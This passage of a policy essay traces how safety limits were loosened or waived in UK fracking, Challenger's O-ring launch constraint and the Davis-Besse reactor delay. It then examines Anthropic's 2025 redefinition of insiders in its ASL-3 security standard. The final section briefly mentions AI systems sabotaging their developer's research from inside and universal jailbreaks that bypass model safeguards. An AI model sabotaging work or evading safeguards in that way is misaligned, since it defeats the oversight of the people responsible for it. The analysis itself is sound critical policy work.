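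| Magnitude | Amplitude compared with 0.5 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Stop level in England |
| 1.5 | 10 | Preese Hall, 27 May 2011; one report of shaking |
| 1.7 | 16 | Stop level proposed by Cuadrilla's consultants |
| 2.3 | 63 | Preese Hall, 1 April 2011; 23 reports of shaking |
| 2.6 | 126 | Consultants' estimate of the smallest earthquake that could cause damage |
| 2.9 | 251 | Preston New Road, 26 August 2019 |

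These ratios compare earthquakes, but the shaking at a particular house also depends on the ground beneath it. The two instruments closest to the magnitude 1.5 earthquake gave readings that differed by a factor of ten.

A traffic-light system uses earthquake magnitude to control pumping. The operator continues on green, takes extra care on amber and stops on red. Cuadrilla's consultants proposed a red light at magnitude 1.7. Using a German standard for vibration in buildings, they estimated that a magnitude 2.6 earthquake could cause damage. They then subtracted 0.9, the most they expected magnitudes to rise after pumping stopped.

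The allowance for a later rise in magnitude was essential because the two largest earthquakes at Preese Hall struck about ten hours after their treatments, while the well was shut in under high pressure. The largest tremor before the magnitude 2.3 earthquake measured 1.4, so the rise was 0.9, the same as the consultants' allowance.

Green, Styles and Baptie (2012), in *Preese Hall Shale Gas Fracturing Review & Recommendations for Induced Seismic Mitigation*, rejected a stop level of magnitude 1.7 because it would not have triggered any action before the 2.3 earthquake. They recommended 0.5, which the 1.4 tremor would have exceeded. They wanted residents to feel fewer earthquakes, and they wanted a wider margin against damage because monitoring and remedial action take time. They did not think a tremor of 0.5 was dangerous, and they considered structural damage unlikely even at 2.6.

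Green and colleagues gave no formula for 0.5, but the consultants' allowance helps explain it. If a tremor of 0.5 grew by 0.9 after pumping stopped, it would reach 1.4, just below the 1.5 earthquake that one person reported feeling. A stop at 0.5 is therefore meant roughly to keep earthquakes too small for most people to notice, whereas a stop at 1.7 is meant to prevent damage to buildings. Much of the later argument over the number was about which of these purposes it should serve.

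The reviewers also doubted the consultants' claim that further earthquakes were very unlikely. Nobody had identified the fault responsible, and the area might contain many others like it. Westaway and Younger point out in *Quantification of potential macroseismic effects of the induced seismicity that might result* that companies had fracked tens of thousands of wells in the United States without similar earthquakes. Green and colleagues answered this kind of comparison by noting that many American sites were remote and had no monitoring networks, so earthquakes there could have gone unrecorded.

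The government published the review on 17 April 2012 and took public comments until 25 May, according to the Shale Gas Information Platform's *Preese Hall shale gas fracturing revisited* (2012). Anyone could read the proposed stop level of 1.7, the recommended level of 0.5 and the reasons for the difference. Green and colleagues suggested 0.5 for at least the next few operations in the area and said the figure could change with experience.

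### The campaign for a higher limit

Cuadrilla resumed fracking in 2018 at Preston New Road, also near Blackpool. The company had to pause for 18 hours after any tremor of 0.5 or above, according to AOG Digital's *UK Fracking Tsar Quits*. Drill or Drop's *Shale gas commissioner resigns* (2019) reports 56 small tremors linked to the site and at least five pauses. Cuadrilla and Ineos, a chemical company that also wanted to extract shale gas, said the limit could make the industry commercially unviable.

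The companies could point to looser thresholds elsewhere, and the industry's regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, acknowledged in a paper that the UK's were the most precautionary of any jurisdiction. But in the same paper it examined the largest earthquakes elsewhere, those above magnitude 4, and found that operators had no traffic-light system, had failed to follow one, or had used thresholds too high to be effective. This supports a stop level well below 4, but it does not show that 0.5 is better than 1.0 or 1.5.

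In April 2019 Natascha Engel resigned after six months as the government's commissioner for shale gas, a role that linked local communities with the industry. She resigned mainly because the government refused to review the limit. She wrote that a 0.5 tremor was much weaker than the rumble people might feel when walking above an Underground train. Bloomberg's *U.K. Shale Gas Advocate Quits, Citing ‘De Facto’ Fracking Ban* quotes her complaint that policy followed "an environmental lobbying agenda rather than science". Cuadrilla's *Statement from Chief Executive following resignation of shale gas commissioner* (2019) supported her and stressed that explorers had spent hundreds of millions of pounds.

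The limit is based on treating a 0.5 tremor as a warning that the fluid may have reached a fault, though Engel was right that the tremor itself is harmless. Whether the limit is reasonable depends on how often such a tremor leads to a much larger earthquake. If that almost never happens, the pauses waste money and time. Green and colleagues had too little data to estimate the frequency, and the new tremors at Preston New Road could have helped.

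The government said the Oil and Gas Authority was responsible for any review, but the Authority said it was analysing the data, not reviewing the regulations. Green and colleagues had expected experience to inform the stop level, but neither body took responsibility for reconsidering it.

### The 2.9 earthquake and the moratorium

On 26 August 2019 a magnitude 2.9 earthquake struck at Preston New Road, three days after Cuadrilla had last pumped fluid. It was close to the maximum of about 3.0 that Green and colleagues had inferred from coal-mining earthquakes. In November the government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England, after the Oil and Gas Authority concluded that nobody could accurately predict the likelihood or size of such earthquakes.

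The earthquake weakened the case for a higher limit. A traffic-light system works only if small tremors give enough warning and magnitudes don't rise much after pumping stops. The consultants had designed the 1.7 limit to keep earthquakes below 2.6, but a larger one had occurred even under the 0.5 limit, which meant that the stricter limit could not guarantee safety either. A single earthquake cannot show how often large ones follow small ones, so it does not settle whether a limit of 1.0, for example, would have been reasonable.

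In April 2022, the business department in Boris Johnson's government asked the British Geological Survey to review the science on fracking. The survey found that the UK had too few fracked wells for a valid comparison with earthquake rates in other countries. In September, with gas prices high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium, arguing that the national interest justified tolerating more risk and disturbance. Rishi Sunak restored it in October, soon after he replaced Truss. Nobody had fracked a well in England in the meantime, so neither decision rested on new local evidence about earthquakes.

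Ministers may legitimately raise a stop level because they decide that the country should accept more disturbance in exchange for gas. That is different from raising it because they have learned that the disturbance will be smaller than expected, and they should record publicly which reason justified the change.

### Separating reasons from pressure

The new ash limit followed airline losses and complaints, but this does not show that the CAA gave in, because complaints can also prompt a regulator to examine a bad rule. The board's 45-minute approval is also weak evidence of giving in, because it followed five days of work.

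The manufacturers' behaviour is better evidence. They withheld agreement on 18 and 19 April, when pressure to reopen was already intense, and the CAA waited for them. They had customers to please, but they could also be partly blamed for a crash. The new limit could still stop flights, and it closed airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland in early May. The old rule had depended on aircraft having room to fly round the ash, which they did not have over Europe.

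Given these facts, the April change was a reasoned revision, though it relied on poor engine data. The May increase had weaker support, because the evidence FlightGlobal reported did not include direct tests of engines at 4 milligrams. Rolls-Royce's later work supports running its own engines for an hour at that density, but nobody had that result in 2010. The 14 May briefing explained who had agreed to the 2-milligram limit and when, but omitted the concentrations at which engines had failed. Readers therefore could not check the size of the safety margin, or discover later that it had shrunk by a factor of ten.

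The government gave better public reasons for adopting the fracking limit than for keeping it. Engel's resignation and the companies' warnings show how much they wanted a higher limit, but not that it would have been safe. The government's refusal doesn't show that 0.5 was right either, and the August earthquake doesn't make up for ministers' failure to give a reason in April. The Oil and Gas Authority could have tested the companies' claim by publishing, for stop levels of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7, how many pauses each would have caused at Preston New Road and how large the tremors became after pumping stopped.

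## Keeping the rule but granting exceptions: Challenger and Davis-Besse

The disputes over volcanic ash and fracking were about a published number. An organisation can also keep the number and grant exceptions to it. A waiver may be sensible, because no rule fits every case. But if every case gets a waiver, the rule no longer restricts anything, though people who read it will assume that it does.

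NASA waived the same launch restriction six times in a row before it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986. In late 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, but then let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Less than three weeks after the shutdown, the plant's owner found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's steel lid.

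### How burnt seals became acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed every joint against the burning gas inside. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because gas leaked through a joint in the right booster.

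A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers investigated the accident. According to its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When rings came back burnt from flights, both organisations raised the amount of damage they would accept.

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA did |
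|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | Kept flying; the next top-level review did not discuss it |
| February 1984 | Erosion of rings in two joints | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Soot past the first ring and heat damage to a second ring | Called the risk acceptable |
| April 1985 | In one joint, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the second had lost 0.032 | Restricted launches, then waived the restriction |

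Thiokol estimated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, so the margin was about 5%. The estimate assumed that the first ring would seal, but on the April 1985 flight it did not.

One of NASA's checks made the damage more common. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to make sure they sealed. Raising the air pressure made the check more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which let jets of hot gas through. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints went from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Officials from both organisations testified that they knew about this side effect.

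NASA had already waived one rule for these joints. The shuttle's requirements included a backup for parts like this, and the second ring was supposed to serve as one. Tests showed that the joint bent open as pressure rose, so the second ring might lose contact with the metal. In December 1982 Marshall stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, which meant the joint no longer met the requirement. L. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Two other officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied any connection, and said that people regarded the boosters as one of the programme's smallest worries.

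After the waiver, managers continued to think of the joint as redundant. Glynn Lunney, who had approved the waiver at an earlier stage, testified that he still expected the second ring to work unless the parts fit badly. In February 1985, a top-level review accepted the latest damage partly because of "redundancy", more than two years after Marshall had stopped counting on it.

### The 1985 launch constraint

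On 25 June, Thiokol opened the worst joint from the April 1985 flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by placing a launch constraint on all later flights. According to a 1980 Marshall letter, such a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight in question.

Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He testified that it required him to present the data at the review before each flight and show that the latest damage was within "our experience base", meaning that it resembled earlier damage. Each damaged flight added to that base and made the next waiver easier to justify. The 1980 letter had set a much harder condition, that managers show the damage would not happen again. Mulloy could hardly have met it, because four of the six flights came back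 with eroded rings in the nozzle joints.

The constraint covered the joint at the nozzle, but Challenger's leak was in a field joint, one of the joints between the steel cases. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not restricted the field joints too, since the same kind of erosion estimate had just failed at the nozzle. He said he had not really thought about it, then suggested that the stronger leak check on the field joints would have exposed a ring that could not seal. Although the waivers did not concern the joint that failed, applying the constraint as written would have kept Challenger on the ground until Thiokol had a fix, because no shuttle could fly without its nozzle joints.

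### Who knew about the waivers

NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's manager in Houston, Arnold Aldrich. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official responsible for the launch, knew about this one. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the briefing documents for any flight review. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known of the constraint either, although the company's letters cited the number of the record that imposed it.

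Officials at headquarters did know about the damage. On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall gave them a list of every incident, called the lack of a good second seal in the field joints "most critical", and advised that it was safe to keep flying. Aldrich's office had no part in this briefing. The Commission concluded that the briefing alone should have led to repairs before the next flight.

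By January 1986 the constraint had almost disappeared from the records. In December Marshall's director of engineering had wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem, though its engineers were still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, why he would close it then, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but that staff had mistakenly marked the problem closed, so nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's review.

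The dates fit this explanation only loosely. The entry calling the problem closed is from 23 January, so it cannot explain the silence at the top-level review on 15 January. An earlier entry, from 18 December, recorded only that Marshall had received Thiokol's request, though staff may have treated that as a closure. Either way, Challenger flew with no recorded waiver of a constraint that Mulloy believed was still in force.

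### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), and the flight at 53°F had the worst leak past a first ring in a field joint. The joint had to seal within a fraction of a second, but cold rubber springs back slowly. In a Thiokol test that imitated a joint opening, a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

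That evening, Thiokol's engineers and managers held a teleconference with NASA staff at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He later told the Rogers Commission that the existing rules set a minimum air temperature of 31°F but no minimum temperature for the joints.

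Thiokol then left the call for about half an hour. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend launching. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its advice. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol had asked for the break.

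Before earlier flights, Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not notice the change until days later. The change decided the outcome because the evidence was inconclusive, which would have stopped the launch if Thiokol had still had to prove that the boosters were safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, because even on Challenger five of them held.

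McDonald also argued that NASA had approved the boosters only for temperatures of 40°F or more. Mulloy replied that this limit referred to the average temperature of the solid fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold. On Mulloy's reading, one cold night would hardly ever be enough to violate the limit.

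Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, decided not to tell Aldrich about the argument. Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, did not hear of it either. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known of Thiokol's advice. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had invited a safety representative to the call.

### What 24 successful flights could show

Mulloy's argument from 24 successful flights sounds stronger than it is. Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of disaster and that one flight does not affect another. The chance of n flights in a row without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that the record leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5%:

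(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 24 flights, 3/24 is 12.5%, and the exact answer is 11.7%. So even if the shuttle had a 12% chance of disaster on every flight, it would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 24 flights safely. This is an upper limit and not a best guess, but it takes about 300 flights without a disaster to bring the limit down to 1%. The six flights that Mulloy waived leave open a risk as high as 39% per flight.

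Even these limits make the launch look safer than it was. The calculation is valid only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones, but Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. It also counts a flight with burnt O-rings as a full success. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn does not make the next one safer.

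NASA and Thiokol could have learned more from past flights. On the night of the conference, managers looked only at flights with damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the Commission picked the cut-off after seeing the data, but the evidence was still far from "inconclusive".

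Evidence from similar equipment can make up for a short record. When Thiokol argued for flying without a reliable backup, it cited the Titan III, an Air Force rocket that had flown more than a thousand joints without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the risk based on that record was below about 0.3% per joint. But insulation in the Titan's joints fitted tightly enough to keep most of the gas away from the ring, while the shuttle's rings had to take the full pressure. George Morefield, the engineer who described the Titan's record to Mulloy in 1984, thought a shuttle joint was more likely to fail.

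### Whether the managers knew

Many people concluded that the managers had understood the danger and launched Challenger anyway to keep to the schedule. Some official findings support this. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The Commission also found that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer.

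The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which a group meets an unexpected result, studies it, decides it is tolerable, and then uses it as the baseline for judging the next one. The people involved believe throughout that they are following the rules, and no single step seems reckless to them.

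Vaughan's other concept, structural secrecy, explains why nobody outside the group stepped in. The way an organisation divides its work and passes on information can keep people from seeing a danger even if nobody means to hide it. In February 1985, for example, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis warning that cold made leaks more likely. By the time it reached the top-level review, it had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Aldrich found that Marshall had not classified the erosion as an anomaly, so his office never received the reports required for one. Structural secrecy could also explain why an organisation's published list of policy changes is incomplete.

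Vaughan's account fits the years before 1986 well. Mulloy imposed the constraint himself, which he probably would not have done if he wanted to hide the problem. The account fits the evening before the launch less well, because Thiokol's engineers had not come to accept cold launches as normal. Their managers heard a clear warning and overruled it within half an hour of NASA's objection. The only new technical point Mason recalled from the break was an older test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. Mason denied that NASA's remarks affected him much, but Boisjoly thought the managers were under great pressure.

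Vaughan agreed that NASA was under pressure to launch, but argued that the pressure had shaped what people considered normal, so they did not see themselves as trading safety for the schedule. If she is right, replacing the managers would not have been enough, because their successors would have inherited the same baseline and the same one-page charts.

### Davis-Besse: a deadline moved by seven weeks

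At Davis-Besse, metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head of the reactor vessel, a steel lid six inches thick. If a nozzle cracked far enough around its circumference, the pressure could eject it and let cooling water escape. After the operator of a South Carolina plant found cracked nozzles in 2001, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why the reactors were safe without an inspection. Davis-Besse was one of 14 plants due for inspection that autumn, according to CBS News.

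The inspection required a shutdown, so FirstEnergy, the owner, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to stop the reactor for refuelling. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, describes what happened next. The case for waiting was weak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. Davis-Besse was not allowed to operate with such a leak, and a FirstEnergy manager acknowledged that it probably had one.

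The NRC had no guidance for this kind of decision, so its staff used five principles meant for requests to change a plant's licence. In September 2001 the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five. The NRC did not give its reasons in writing until December 2002, when it concluded that none of the principles ruled out the decision.

| Principle | Staff view, September 2001 | NRC's written reasons, December 2002 |
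|---|---|---|
| Meet the inspection rules | Met | Met |
| Keep several layers of protection | Not met | Met; all three barriers to a release were intact |
| Keep a safety margin | Not met | Met; the largest cracks at other plants had left enough sound metal |
| Add little risk of core damage | Not met; the estimate was near the limit and very uncertain | Met |
| Monitor the head and nozzles | Not met | Not relevant to a delay of six weeks |

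In late November the staff sent a shutdown order to the agency's commissioners for review. The NRC then told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's decision. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February, lower its operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F, and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order.

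One NRC official called FirstEnergy's measures "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The staff did think the operator would reduce the risk, but they learned only after approving the delay that this person would also have other duties.

NRC inspectors recorded that the plant shut down on 16 February. FirstEnergy found the hole on 7 March. Boric acid in the leaking water had dissolved the steel down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

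The hole had taken years to form, so the delay did not cause it. The NRC (2004) pointed out in its reply to a draft of GAO's report that a shutdown in December would have revealed the same corrosion. But because of the delay, the reactor ran for almost seven more weeks with little more than the lining holding back the water at that spot.

As at Thiokol, the people who wanted to stop now had to prove their case. GAO found that the NRC thought it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown, but the only way to get that proof was to shut the plant and look. The NRC replied that nobody had raised a legal objection to the order and that legal weakness was not its stated reason for dropping it. This makes the decision harder to understand, because it means the agency could have issued the order and chose not to.

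### Cost and the missing reasons

In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the conclusion.

GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable because the NRC's records were so thin. The NRC's own guidance required it to document decisions in enough detail for outsiders to examine them, but GAO found no minutes of the meeting that approved the delay and no analysis of how FirstEnergy's measures had changed the staff's view of the five principles. The NRC had promised FirstEnergy a written assessment soon after the decision. It sent the assessment a year later, and said it was responding to criticism from its own task force.

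By then the agency had known about the hole for nine months. A statement that all the barriers were intact could only describe what the staff had believed in 2001, and readers had no record from that time to compare it with.

GAO and the NRC also disagreed about the size of the risk. According to GAO, the NRC had estimated that the cracked nozzles raised the chance of core damage by 5.4 in 100,000 per year, which was more than its guidelines allowed. The NRC replied that this was the figure for a whole year of operation. The delay lasted only 0.13 of a year, so the agency put the added risk at about 5 in a million, which was acceptable. (Multiplying the two figures gives 7 in a million, but that is a small difference beside the one in dispute.)

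The NRC is right that a shorter delay carries less risk, but its method considers each delay alone, so it would also approve a second delay of seven weeks, and a third. Eight of them would keep the plant running for about a year and add the full 5.4 in 100,000. The estimate itself was also doubtful. GAO's consultants said that it ignored corrosion of the head and that the NRC had not analysed how uncertain it was. The NRC replied that it had understood from FirstEnergy that workers had cleaned the acid off the head. It added that the Justice Department was investigating what the company had told it.

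The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. It argued that existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and that senior managers should decide the unusual ones after consulting experts. That is a reasonable defence of discretion, but the managers left no record of how they had used that discretion, and the NRC's argument does not explain why.

### What a waiver log would have to show

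A useful log would begin with the exact wording of the rule and the condition for lifting it. Mulloy would then have had to explain, beside the words "will not occur", why he expected no more burnt rings. The log would also keep a running count of exceptions. The entry for Challenger would have shown a seventh waiver in a row, after four of the previous six flights had come back with eroded nozzle rings. For a plant like Davis-Besse, the count would include the total risk added by all extensions so far, so that nobody could approve a year's delay by granting seven-week extensions one at a time.

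Each entry should name who asked for the waiver, who granted it and who objected. It should go automatically to someone above the person who granted it. Aldrich and Moore would then have learned of the constraint in July 1985 even if Marshall had not told them.

Whoever grants an exception should log the reasons on the day of the decision, including the cost of stopping if that played a part. A regulator may have good grounds to consider cost, and if the NRC had written this down, it could have answered its Inspector General with a document.

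Every waiver also needs an end date and a list of conditions that someone checks. FirstEnergy met the end date on Davis-Besse's waiver, but nobody confirmed the operator's duties before the NRC relied on them. Closing a problem's entry should take the same evidence as lifting the rule, and someone outside the project should check that evidence. Russell's 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem included tests that Thiokol had not yet run.

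## Redefining what an AI safety threshold covers

A waiver usually leaves some trace, because somebody has to approve it. An organisation can avoid needing a waiver by redefining the terms of the rule, as the plant operator did by leaving fires out of the risk calculation. AI developers can do something similar by changing a few words, because their safety frameworks mostly describe dangerous abilities and required safeguards in prose.

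Readers can judge a new wording by listing the cases that the old text covered and the new text does not. If there are any, the new text is easier to comply with. It may also be more accurate if those cases carry little risk. If outsiders cannot tell which cases are no longer covered, the wording has become vaguer.

### What ASL-3 requires

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level has a deployment standard to guard against misuse by users and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters or monitoring. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, where security only had to stop most opportunistic attackers.

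Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set two capability thresholds that called for ASL-3 security. The first was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold also required the ASL-3 deployment standard. A model reached the second if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

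To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its model weights. It had to plan for attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. It did not have to plan for governments that specifically targeted the company, or for about ten other groups with similar resources.

Anthropic announced the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), this was its first deployment under ASL-3. The company had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold but could not clearly rule it out.

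### The insider exclusion

Eight days earlier, on 14 May, Anthropic had replaced version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 2.2. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but Anthropic had changed the footnote attached to those words.

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
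| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights" |

In version 2.2, whether an insider counts as "sophisticated" depends only on their access to the relevant systems, not on their skill, as the word would normally suggest. A new recruit with standing access counts as sophisticated, while an expert hacker in the sales department who cannot get access counts as basic.

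How much the exclusion matters depends on how many people have access. Suppose 60 of a company's 1,000 employees have standing access and another 240 can request it. The new footnote would let the company leave all 300 out of its ASL-3 defences. With only ten such people, the exclusion would be much smaller. Anthropic did not give its own number in the policy.

The definitions also overlap. Version 2.2 defines a basic insider as someone who "does not have" persistent or time-limited access. An employee who could request access but has not done so meets both this definition and that of a sophisticated insider, so the 240 people in the example are both in scope and out of scope.

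The part of the change that concerns foreign states is smaller than it looks, because the main text of both versions already excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, including through "insider compromise". The more important exclusion covers employees with access who steal the weights for themselves, a criminal group or a rival company.

### Anthropic's reasons and Greenblatt's criticism

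Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards that works on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect that risk. For automated research, the danger was generally that an AI system would sabotage Anthropic's work from the inside, which does not require theft.

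The day after the release, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements" (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He pointed out that Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights, and suspected that a large share of its technical staff might have access to one.

He also argued that the exclusion weakened protection against outsiders, since hackers commonly break into an employee's account and use that person's access. Anthropic's list of attackers still included organised cybercrime groups, but the insider commitment no longer covered many of the employees whose accounts they might use. Anthropic could reply that a hacked employee is the victim of an outside attack, so its defences must still stop the hackers, and the exclusion covers only employees who take part willingly.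 The footnote does not make clear which reading is right.

On the weapons threshold, Greenblatt thought that somebody might steal a model for its commercial value and that copies could then spread to people who wanted it for worse purposes. Anthropic's argument is still fairly strong here, because a jailbreak gives many users access at once, whereas a thief has to steal the weights, run the model and share it. Greenblatt had some sympathy with the view that security mattered less for this threshold.

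Anthropic's argument about automated research is weaker. As Greenblatt noted, a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research, and ASL-3 security had to be enough until a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It is also hard to see why Anthropic's policy required a standard against theft at the threshold for automated research if the danger from such a model does not depend on theft.

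*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the "corporate espionage teams" on Anthropic's list include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run Anthropic's models in their data centres. Some people at those companies may have access to machines that process the weights. The new footnote puts these people out of scope if they count as insiders. Otherwise, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against them. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", which favours the reading that they are not insiders, but Anthropic did not define "insider".

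The new wording was easier to meet than the old one. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security fell short of the old standard when it decided that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, which would have violated its own policy. He acknowledged innocent explanations, such as that the company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep.

Three facts would largely settle the matter: the date when Anthropic decided that the model needed ASL-3, its last security assessment against version 2.1, and the number of people who had access or could request it. The timing alone suggests a breach but does not prove one, because a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time is also likely to discover which parts of it are badly written.

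The definition of ASL-3 remained important after Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new policy still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

### A published change that was easy to miss

Anthropic disclosed the new footnote in the policy's changelog and on its website, where it also published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every difference from the previous version. Greenblatt praised the company for making changes easy to see. This disclosure was far better than WHO's handling of its 2009 edit to its description of a pandemic, which it did not explain.

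But readers of the website could have underestimated the change. Anthropic called it "a minor revision" there and wrote that it now excluded "sophisticated insiders", without adding that the term covered anyone with the relevant access. The changelog also left out this definition, which appeared only in the redline and in footnote 11 of the policy.

A similar problem had arisen in October 2024, when Anthropic revised its ASL-2 security standard and removed a commitment to protect against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic disclosed the removal and said the reason was that models at ASL-2 had not yet reached potentially harmful capabilities. But the changelog listed the removal under a heading that began with "Clarified", so someone skimming the headings for weaker commitments would probably have missed it.

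### The promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would define the next level of danger before it had a model close to that level. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had applied ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4.

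An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which changed "ASL" from a term for both models and safeguards to a term for safeguards only. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was nearing those thresholds, and that the current policy did not include them.

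Both sides were partly right, because they were referring to different things that Anthropic might define:

- The capability thresholds were in version 2.2. One of them was the ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.
- The warning tests were missing, as Obsolete had reported.
- The safeguards that make up ASL-4 were mostly missing too. Anthropic planned to describe them in a future update, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached a threshold requiring them.

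Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 2.1, 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4, so the release did not break it. In the changelog for that version, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the promise. It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so defining the next level each time would add unnecessary complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

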